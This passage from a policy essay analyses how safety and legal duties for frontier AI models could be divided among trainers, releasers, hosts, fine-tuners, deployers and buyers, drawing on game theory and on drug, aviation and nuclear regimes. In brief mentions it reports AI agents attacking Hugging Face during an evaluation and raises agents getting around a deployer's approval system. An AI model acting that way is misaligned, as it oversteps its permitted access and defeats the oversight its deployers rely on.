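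More generally, if the specialist must reach a minimum of m, a generalist that invests nothing earns m/2. This is more than 0.1875 if m is above 0.375. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one improves safety up to the point where the companies abandon the product.

| Minimum required | Safety from the generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
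|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 from the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 from the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the generalist | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 from the generalist, 1 from the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict minimum on the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the generalist takes all the profit, investing just enough to keep the specialist from dropping out. A minimum on the generalist alone never makes the product less safe, though in this example it reduces the generalist's profit.

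Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring is possible in a large class of games with both performance and safety. Suppose a company adds performance x and safety y at a cost of ax² + 2kxy + by², and each unit of performance brings in revenue r and each unit of safety brings in q. The number k is negative if work on safety makes performance cheaper, and positive if it makes performance more expensive. The proof requires k to be smaller than √(ab), aq/r and br/q for both companies, so that safety and performance don't interfere with each other so much that a company would invest in only one. Under these conditions, some minimum safety requirement just below the level without regulation will backfire.

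The proof doesn't show that backfiring is likely or severe. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games with different minimums and revenue splits. Backfiring occurred only in a narrow range and reduced safety modestly. It occurred under all three bargaining rules they tried, so letting the companies negotiate the split doesn't reliably prevent it. The range also depends on the revenue split. In the simple game, it shrinks to minimums between 0.475 and 0.5 if the generalist gets only a tenth of the revenue.

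### When rules on both leave both better off

With minimums of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, the final safety level doubles and both companies earn more than without rules. The higher earnings may seem strange, since the companies could have chosen those levels voluntarily.

Neither can trust the other to keep such an agreement. Once the generalist has invested 0.5, the specialist does better by adding only 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5. The specialist's profit rises to 0.31, and the generalist's falls to 0.13, less than it would have earned with no agreement. The generalist expects this, so it doesn't invest the 0.5. A legal minimum makes the specialist's promise credible.

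The minimums still have to be at the right level. If the specialist's minimum is always twice the generalist's, both companies gain as long as the generalist's is between 0.25 and 0.75. Above 0.75 they earn less than they would without rules, and above 1 they abandon the product. Very light rules on both can also backfire. If the generalist must supply 0.05 and the specialist must reach 0.4, the generalist supplies only 0.05 and the product again ends up at 0.4.

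In the full game, the proof that both companies can gain also excludes cases where k is strongly negative. If work on safety already makes performance much cheaper, the companies may be investing enough in safety and performance that further requirements don't increase their profits.

### The assumptions behind the result

The most important assumption is that the specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves undone. This is plausible for filters, which either company can add, but much less so for a dangerous ability hidden in the weights. Laufer himself writes in Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that a company building on a model can't easily find weaknesses it has inherited. If the specialist couldn't meet the minimum without the generalist's help, the generalist would have to help or lose its revenue. But if the regulator couldn't detect those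 weaknesses either, a dangerous product could pass its tests.

In the game, the specialist also can't make the model less safe, but the experiments reviewed by Williams and colleagues show that real modifiers can. This strengthens the case for a duty on companies like D, because a good base model doesn't guarantee a safe product.

The result also depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company would invest in it without rules, and a minimum couldn't make things worse. A hospital will pay for fewer wrong diagnoses, but it has less reason to pay extra for a model that is harder to use in a cyberattack on someone else. Rules about ordinary product quality may therefore be more likely to backfire than rules about catastrophic risks. By the same reasoning, companies are less likely to profit from strict rules on catastrophic risks.

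Sharing the work saves money in the game because each extra unit of work costs a company more than the last. Reaching a safety level of 1 costs 0.5 if the two companies split the work equally, but 1 if either does it all. If one company were much better at the work, having it do nearly everything could be cheaper.

The game has one generalist and, in the proofs, one specialist. With several generalists, the specialist could choose a supplier that had invested in safety, which might prevent the backfiring. The companies also split revenue by a fixed percentage. A contract that paid the generalist only if its model passed certain tests might work as well as regulation, provided the tests were reliable.

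Laufer and colleagues say they aren't measuring or recommending any particular law, but they do offer historical parallels. In one, investigations documented fatal crashes involving delivery firms that worked for Amazon. Amazon's policies put the firms under pressure, while Amazon said the contractors were responsible. The case is a good example of a powerful company leaving safety to its contractors, but it doesn't show that a weak rule reduced safety, because we don't know what would have happened without the rule.

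Laufer argues that debates about which single company is best placed to prevent harm miss the point. This is a fair criticism of looking for one cheapest cost avoider for the entire product, but it is less persuasive against looking for the cheapest cost avoider for each precaution. A is probably the cheapest cost avoider for examining the training data, D for testing its own changes, and E for checking that doctors aren't relying on the system too much. The lesson from the game is that a duty on D shouldn't give A a reason to stop doing its part.

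### Teichmann's four roles

Teichmann proposes dividing duties in roughly this way, based on control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Capability means having the skills, access and resources to carry out a duty, which isn't the same as having enough money to compensate victims. A rich investment fund could pay for an accident but might have nobody who could test a model.

| Role | Main duties |
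|---|---|
| Model provider | Test for general dangers before release, document the model and tell other companies about its limits |
| Fine-tuner | Document its changes and test the model for its narrower use |
| Integrator, which builds the model into a product | Assess the risks of that use, check that the product works for it and write instructions |
| Deployer | Train staff, supervise and monitor the system, and stop using it if it becomes dangerous |

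The same company can have several roles. Teichmann would adjust the duties to a company's means, so a small fine-tuner wouldn't have to retrain a model to fix flaws in the original. He justifies the deployer's duties partly on the grounds that it benefits from the system. A bank that saves money by using AI to assess loans, for example, should spend some of the savings on supervising the system.

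The scheme is sensible about what each company can do, but it doesn't account enough for how the companies respond to one another. Teichmann argues that their incentives align because each benefits from an accurate system. In the game, both companies also benefit from safety, yet the generalist stops investing in it when the specialist has to make up the shortfall.

Teichmann's principles can also conflict, and he doesn't rank them. Suppose A publishes its model's weights for free. It still knows the most about the model, but it earns nothing directly and can't control the copies. Teichmann accepts the loss of control as a reason to relax some of the provider's duties. But A had full control when it decided to publish, and nobody will have that much again. That seems a reason for stricter testing before release, even if A has fewer duties afterwards.

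The scheme doesn't give the host a separate role either. C might count as an integrator if it built a product around the model, but not if it only ran the model and sold access to it. Yet C may be the only company that can cut off a dangerous customer.

### The case for leaving particular actions to the deployer

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that the organisation using an AI agent should usually have the last word on whether the agent takes an important action. Suppose an agent at hospital E wants to send a patient's file to an outside laboratory. The company that developed the model doesn't know whether the hospital has approved that laboratory, whether the patient has agreed or who at the hospital can authorise an exception. E does, and it will have to explain the decision if something goes wrong.

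Wang argues that the "provider", meaning the lab that develops a frontier model, should decide whether to release it or give it access to dangerous tools, because the provider sees the warning signs first. If an action also raises concerns that fall to the deployer, both should have to approve it. The provider can set minimum safeguards that apply to every customer.

A possible objection is that thousands of deployers will make decisions of uneven quality. Wang replies that a uniform rule from the lab still can't settle whether a particular hospital may disclose a particular file. This is convincing for ordinary business decisions. The evidence that public policy is moving in the same direction is weaker, consisting of a reading of official documents from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, along with industry surveys. In one IBM survey, two-thirds of technology chiefs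 said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. Wang also acknowledges a risk of bias, because the paper is closely connected to a system for recording and approving agents' actions.

The main argument for deployer authority is that the deployer bears the consequences, which is often only partly true. If an agent attacks another company's computers, most of the harm falls on that company, and a small deployer may be unable to pay for it. Authority over particular actions also achieves little if the agent can get around the approval system, so it depends on somebody having tested whether the agent will obey when the deployer refuses an action.

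Wang treats the company that develops a frontier model as the one that releases it. Giving the release decision to the lab doesn't settle who is responsible for that decision when one company develops the model and another releases it. In the example, A trained the model and has the technical evidence, but B decided to release it.

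## Whether a separate role of model provider can be defined

Each regime assigns legal duties to whoever performs a certain act, and the act differs from regime to regime. The first table lists these acts and shows who would have the duties in the running example, in which company A trains a model, its parent B releases it, C hosts it, D trains it further, hospital E uses D's version, and F may later buy all the rights. The second table shows what happens when the product changes hands or someone else works on it.

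| Regime | What creates the main duties | Must the duty-holder have made the product? | Local presence | Whom it binds in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines (US) | Applying to test or sell a drug | No | Someone with a US address must countersign | B, if it signs the application |
| Medicines (EU) | Applying to test or sell a drug | No | Authorisation holder needs to be based in the Union; a foreign trial sponsor normally needs a representative | B, or its European subsidiary |
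| Aircraft | Applying for a certificate, or operating an aircraft | The builder must; the holder of the design approval need not | A US design approval can go to a foreign buyer only if the two countries have an agreement | A or B for the original, D for its changes, E for its own use |
| Medical devices (EU) | Selling under one's own name | No | Representative | B, and D for its version |
| Nuclear power | Operating a plant | No | The plant is in the country | E if read literally, though C is the closer match |
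| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the market under one's own name | No, but must at least have had it developed | Representative | B |
| US state laws and the FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes, or have initiated the training | None | A, and B if it initiated the training |
| US export controls | Controlling the sending of an item abroad | No | Licence holder must be subject to US jurisdiction | B, D for its version, and F after a sale |
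| China's generative AI rules | Offering a service to the public | No | None in the measures themselves | C or D, if it serves the Chinese public |

| Regime | After a sale | After delegation | After a modification by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines (US) | Buyer takes over on a stated date | Trial contractor answers for duties transferred in writing | Seller of the altered drug normally needs its own approval |
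| Medicines (EU) | Buyer takes over once the Commission agrees, for Union-wide authorisations | Trial sponsor stays responsible | Seller of the altered drug normally needs its own authorisation |
| Aircraft | Design approval passes to the buyer; the EU checks competence first | Designer and builder divide the work by agreement | Modifier answers for the change |
| Medical devices (EU) | A buyer that sells under its own name becomes the manufacturer | Manufacturer keeps the main duties | Modifier answers for the whole device if the change may affect compliance |
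| Nuclear power | US regulator must consent | Operator stays responsible | Operator stays responsible |
| EU AI Act | No procedure; B probably stays responsible | Provider stays responsible | Modifier answers, generally above one third of the original computing power |
| US state laws and the FRONTIER Act | Trainer probably stays bound; buyer is bound only if it is a frontier developer itself | No rule on dividing the work | Unclear whether the original computing power counts |
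| US export controls | Licence passes only with written approval | Licence holder must tell others which conditions apply to them | Whoever controls the export of the new version answers for it |
| China's generative AI rules | Whoever now runs the service answers for it | Technical supporter has duties of its own | Modifier generally needs its own filing |

Most of these regimes can impose duties on a company that didn't make the product. The American AI laws are the main exception, but even they can bind B if B ordered A to do the training.

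Medicines, aircraft and nuclear law also require somebody to identify themselves to a regulator before the dangerous activity begins. For example, nobody can lawfully start a drug trial or run a reactor until a regulator has the name of a responsible company. California doesn't require companies to tell the state that they are training a frontier model, but the EU requires providers to notify the European Commission while they are developing one of the most advanced models.

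The regimes differ most in how they treat the sale of a model. Neither the EU AI Act nor the American AI laws clearly make F responsible for a model it has bought.

Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, already separates some of these roles. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a full translation. A developer trains or otherwise builds a model or system and directly controls the technical method, data or parameters. A provider puts an AI system into circulation or use under its own name, whoever developed it. After a serious incident, both must fix, suspend or recall the system. A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a contact in Vietnam and, for some systems, a commercial presence or an authorised representative. But the provider role covers AI systems, and the law has no equivalent role for a company that releases only a model.

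### Would the role need drug-style approval?

A drug company accepts the duties of an authorisation holder because it can't sell the drug otherwise. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the same system would suit frontier AI. Under approval regulation, as the paper defines it, a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

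Approval works in medicine partly because a drug's molecule stays the same, so the FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients who took it. But companies throughout an AI supply chain can alter a model's parameters or embed the model in *scaffolding*, software that lets it use tools or carry out a task in steps. Either can change the risks, making it unclear whether the changed model needs a new approval and whether an incident with one version is evidence about the others.

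This problem would affect a model provider even if no approval were required. If hospital E reports that D's version gave dangerous advice, the regulator has to decide whether the report concerns B's model, D's or both before it can tell which company is responsible.

Carpenter and Ezell find other differences. A drug that fails in trials usually goes unused, but a thief can still run a model that its developer has abandoned. Researchers can detect liver damage and estimate how often a drug causes it, but nobody has comparable statistics for AI catastrophes. Companies that deploy a model may make important safety decisions without the expertise or confidential information needed to test it properly. Laboratories might also train models without the regulator noticing, although their computing suppliers could report them.

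Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of well-defined risks the greatest obstacles, ahead of defining the product. They don't conclude that approval is impossible. American drug regulators had no general power to keep new drugs off the market when regulation began in 1906, and gained one only in the 1930s.

They also explain that approval can influence a company long after its first product, because a drug company that will need approval for future drugs has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. An AI lab that releases several models a year would have the same reason, but an investment fund like F, which buys one model and plans no others, would not. Even in medicine the incentive has limits. One study they cite found that companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years after the FDA approved their drugs in 2008.

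The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is more optimistic. It draws on interviews with 20 experts and compares general-purpose models with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest risk category. It argues that the models are at least as complex as these devices and could pose equally severe risks. It therefore recommends requiring approval before a model reaches the market and advance notice of large training runs.

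The main attraction of the gate is that the developer has to prove its model is safe. Interviewed in *An FDA for AI?* (Hendrix, 2023), Connor Dunlop, one of the report's authors, contrasted this with the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which had arranged early access to models but had to find the dangers itself. His co-author Merlin Stein added that the FDA had built its system over a century and that AI regulators would have to start much faster.

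The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that approval could be expensive enough to favour large companies, and that the FDA mostly assesses products for narrow uses. It also warns that regulators may depend too heavily on industry experts. To avoid this, it wants AI regulators to have at least as much money as regulators in fields such as aviation. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff.

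These two papers can be partly reconciled, because a legislature could require the company responsible for a model to register without requiring the government to approve every model. Registration is much cheaper than approval, and would be useful even while tests for catastrophic risk remain poor. But it would give the company less reason to comply, so the law would need substantial fines or a power to suspend releases.

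### Proposals for licences and registers

The published proposal closest to creating a licence holder for frontier models would split the role across separate licences for running a data centre, developing a model and deploying it. It appears in an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In the article's example, OpenAI would apply for a licence to train a model in one of Microsoft's approved data centres, and then for another to offer the model to customers.

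In the running example, A could hold the development licence and B the deployment licence. The regulator would then know whom to contact at each stage. This split would also need a rule for the handover, because B can't assess the model for release without A's test results.

The campaign group ControlAI also proposes licences, and deals with modifications more directly. A modified model would have to remain compliant, particularly if the modification made it more capable. An application substantially similar to an existing licence would get automatic approval if it involved no significant increase in capabilities. D might therefore get automatic approval for a model that writes better medical notes, but not for one that became much better at hacking.

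Other proposals place duties on familiar parties. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover companies that develop models requiring more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A model liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) centres on the "manufacturer", a term it takes mainly from each state's product liability law. Neither is designed to track who controls a model after a sale.

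*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register that would record who holds each layer of an AI system, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct. This would help a regulator find A's training records after B had sold the model to F. But recording F as the owner wouldn't by itself make F responsible for layers it couldn't control, so a separate rule would still have to assign responsibility.

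### A trial definition

The following definition combines parts of the existing regimes to test whether those parts can form a single role. It isn't taken from any law or bill.

The model provider is the person who controls the decision to make a frontier model available to others. Before doing so, the provider must register with the regulator and have an office or a representative in the jurisdiction. The provider keeps its duties until a successor formally accepts them.

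A definition of model provider can take the idea of control from export law, and advance registration and formal transfer from medicines law. The provider's duties would be the usual ones for frontier models.

Only the first sentence determines who the model provider is. If registration were part of that test, a company could escape the role by not registering. The other two sentences therefore impose duties on a person already identified as the provider.

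In the running example, B is the model provider of the original model because it decides on the release. A is not, although B will need A's help. D is the model provider of its own version. C is not a model provider as long as it hosts the model with B's permission and B can end the arrangement. F takes over from B as model provider on the day F accepts the duties.

The definition of a model provider also depends on what counts as a frontier model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses having the legislature write a broad definition and let an agency update the technical details. That approach would suit this role, since the legislature could decide who is responsible while the agency adjusted which models were covered.

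### Testing the definition on five cases

#### A model used only inside the company

Suppose B never releases A's model but uses it to write code and train the next model. B has not decided to offer A's model to others, so it has no provider under the trial definition. The definition therefore fails to cover a model that may be more dangerous than anything B sells.

Adding internal use to the definition would solve only part of the problem. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before ordinary use of the experimental models had begun. To cover such a case, somebody has to register before training starts.

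A law could require whoever controls a planned training run to register as the first model provider, and to pass the role on if someone else will decide on the model's release. Registration before training is feasible because developers can estimate in advance how much computing power a run will use. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, similarly imposed reporting duties on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" certain models.

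#### Joint development

Suppose a university and two companies train a model together, and any release requires the votes of two of the three. No partner controls the decision alone, so again no one meets the definition, but this time EU rules on clinical trials already contain a solution. Each partner could have every duty until all three agreed in writing to divide the duties differently and registered one partner as the main contact.

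The case is harder if each partner has its own copy of the weights and may release it independently. Each partner then controls a release, so each would have to register before making one. The partners could share most of the documentation, but each would remain responsible for the safeguards on its own service. If one partner published the weights, the others could no longer contain the model, so the partners would have good reason to restrict publication in their original contract.

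#### Heavy modification

The EU's one-third indicator doesn't make D a provider, and in California D's status depends on an ambiguous clause. The trial definition makes D the model provider of its own version because D decides whether to offer it, so nobody has to find out how much computing power A used.

But by the same reasoning, a student who spends $50 fine-tuning a model and uploads the result would also be a model provider. The definition identifies who is responsible but does not specify when a modified model needs a new registration. Sun and colleagues attribute a similar uncertainty in the EU to the AI Act's lack of a clear definition of an AI model.

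Amendments to Canada's lapsed AI bill from the responsible department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), offer one possible test. They would have treated a changed general-purpose system as a distinct one if the change could create different risks, make safeguards less effective or make the public description inaccurate. This would cover cheap changes that remove safeguards, but almost any further training could have one of these effects. The Canadian AI company Cohere asked Parliament to add a materiality threshold so that trivial changes wouldn't trigger the duties.

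A company can't know whether a change is material without checking, so some duty has to apply below the threshold. D could file a short notice and run a standard set of tests. It would register as a full model provider only if the results differed materially from those for B's model. The student could be exempt altogether if he wasn't acting commercially, though the duties would then not cover dangerous models that people give away.

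#### A host with an absent trainer

Suppose A is an independent foreign company that publishes its model's weights and ignores the regulator. C downloads the weights and sells access to the model. On a literal reading, A is the model provider because it controlled the decision to publish, so the regulator is no better off than under California's law.

The definition works better if it refers to making the model available *in the jurisdiction*. C decides whether its own customers there can use the model, and A can't overrule that decision. Under this definition, C would have to register unless A, or someone else acceptable to the regulator, had already accepted the role. This would give large hosts a reason to demand that foreign developers register, much as device makers outside the EU need a representative there.

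The Canadian amendments had a similar fallback. If there were reasonable grounds to believe that the earlier safety steps were incomplete, whoever managed the operation of a general-purpose system would have had to make sure they were completed. This would have been demanding for hosts, because some steps concerned data that somebody else had used to develop the system.

C's duties should be limited to what someone with the weights can do. If its tests show that the model is too dangerous to offer without more information from A, C can decline to host it.

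A hospital that downloads the weights for its own use would still fall outside the definition, because it doesn't offer the model to anyone. This seems acceptable for most hospitals, because health regulators can supervise how they use AI. The gap would be more serious if the user were a company running thousands of autonomous agents.

#### A model provider that becomes insolvent

Finally, suppose B registers properly, publishes the weights and goes bankrupt a year later. Under the definition, B keeps the duties until a successor accepts them. But a buyer would have little reason to accept them, because anyone can already use the model for free and the buyer would have to pay for compliance.

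Regulators' usual powers don't help much either. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists recall requests among the EU's powers, but an insolvent company may have no staff to act on one, and even a solvent company couldn't retrieve the copies.

Some duties can still be met if B prepares for them in advance. B could deposit its test results and training records with the regulator before publishing the weights, and pay into a fund for monitoring. If collecting incident reports and issuing warnings cost $1 million a year, $5 million would pay for five years, ignoring interest and inflation. Nuclear operators already have to set aside money for dismantling their plants. The fund would make publication more expensive, which could deter universities and small companies. It would be fairer to require the fund only for models whose tests show a severe risk.

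The rule for absent trainers would also require hosts to register for their own services once B had gone. That would protect many ordinary users but do nothing about private copies. The only complete protection is to decide carefully whether to make the weights public in the first place.

#### The revised definition

After these cases, the definition needs several additions:

The model provider is the person who controls whether anyone may use a frontier model or make it available to others. Whoever controls the training must register as the provider before it begins, and keeps the role until a successor formally accepts it. If several people share control, each has the duties until they register one of them as the provider. If nobody within the regulator's reach has the role, whoever offers the model in the jurisdiction takes it on.

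This version still doesn't specify when a modified model becomes a new one. It also can't ensure that anyone looks after published weights once their provider has disappeared, unless the law requires money and records to be set aside in advance.

### If danger begins before release, why not bind the trainer?

Lawfare gives the example of a data centre with poor security, from which another country could steal a newly trained model. The revised definition addresses this by starting with whoever controls the training, but that makes it look much like California's law, so a critic could reasonably ask why legislators should create a new role.

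The revised definition changes who has the duties only when control of a model changes. The duties would move from A to B before the release and from B to F after a sale. In California, F may have no duties. If nearly all developers keep control of the models they train, the new role adds little to a law like SB 53, and amending that law to cover buyers would be simpler.

Moving the duties shouldn't release A completely. A must still protect any copies of the weights it has, and it remains responsible for anything it did wrong before the transfer. Medicines law similarly distinguishes a seller's past conduct from the buyer's present duties.

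### A provider without the training records

A model provider that can't see how a model was trained may be unable to explain an unexpected result or correct its cause. *Regulating AI Agents* describes evidence that software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users, and warns that this works badly when one party is responsible and another has practical control. B could use the new role to shift risk management onto a small distributor, by persuading it to register as the model provider while B kept the data and engineers.

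The law could recognise a transfer only if the new provider had a copy of the records, a right to technical help and the power to stop the model's use. The US drug rule guarantees a buyer only the documents. For AI, a contract could also require A's engineers to help F for, say, two years, although it couldn't stop them from resigning.

These conditions can't apply to C when it hosts a model from an uncooperative foreign developer. The regulator would have to choose between accepting an incomplete file and keeping the model off domestic hosts. Accepting an incomplete file seems reasonable if independent tests show no severe danger, since the same weights will be available elsewhere. Accepting one is harder to defend if the tests are inconclusive.

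Giving one company the main responsibility could also lead other companies to do less, as in the game that Laufer and colleagues studied. D and the hosts would therefore need duties of their own, even if B remained the main contact.

### A shell company

B might register a subsidiary with two employees and no money. The definition rules this out in principle, because a subsidiary that B can overrule doesn't control the decision. But the regulator would have to prove who made the decision, perhaps from private emails and board minutes, and registration was supposed to avoid such disputes.

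A better rule would always hold the registered company responsible, along with anyone who controls it. The regulator could start with that company and investigate the rest of the group later. EU medicines law already does something similar with fines.

The regulator could also check the new provider's competence, as the EU does before someone takes over an aircraft's type certificate. It might ask the provider to show that it can suspend the model within hours and has staff who understand the safety tests. These checks would exclude some genuine small companies as well as shell companies. A small company could hire outside specialists, as drug sponsors do, if it kept the power to act on their advice.

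None of this solves the judgment-proof problem, so the role is better suited to making sure somebody takes precautions than to guaranteeing payment afterwards.

### Does the EU provider already do the job?

Under EU law, a model's provider need not have trained it, and a provider based outside the Union must appoint a representative there. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) also describes the provider's obligations as applying from the start of the main training run and through every later phase of development. On this account, a separate role of model provider would mostly rename an existing one.

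The objection is strong in the EU, but the existing role still has the gaps described earlier. A company that never places its model on the market can argue that it was never a provider. F has no procedure for taking over from B, and C and D usually fall outside the role.

The EU could close these gaps by amending the definition of provider and adding a transfer procedure. A second provider role would create disputes about which "provider" had to act, and companies would have to revise contracts that already use the Act's terms.

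In the United States, where duties depend on who trained the model, a transferable role would be a larger change. Congress could get much the same result without the term "model provider" by stating that a person who acquires control of a frontier model takes on the developer's duties, on a date that both parties report to the regulator. This would be a stronger version of the clause that New York dropped in 2026, because it would depend on control and would still apply if the seller kept a licence to use the model.
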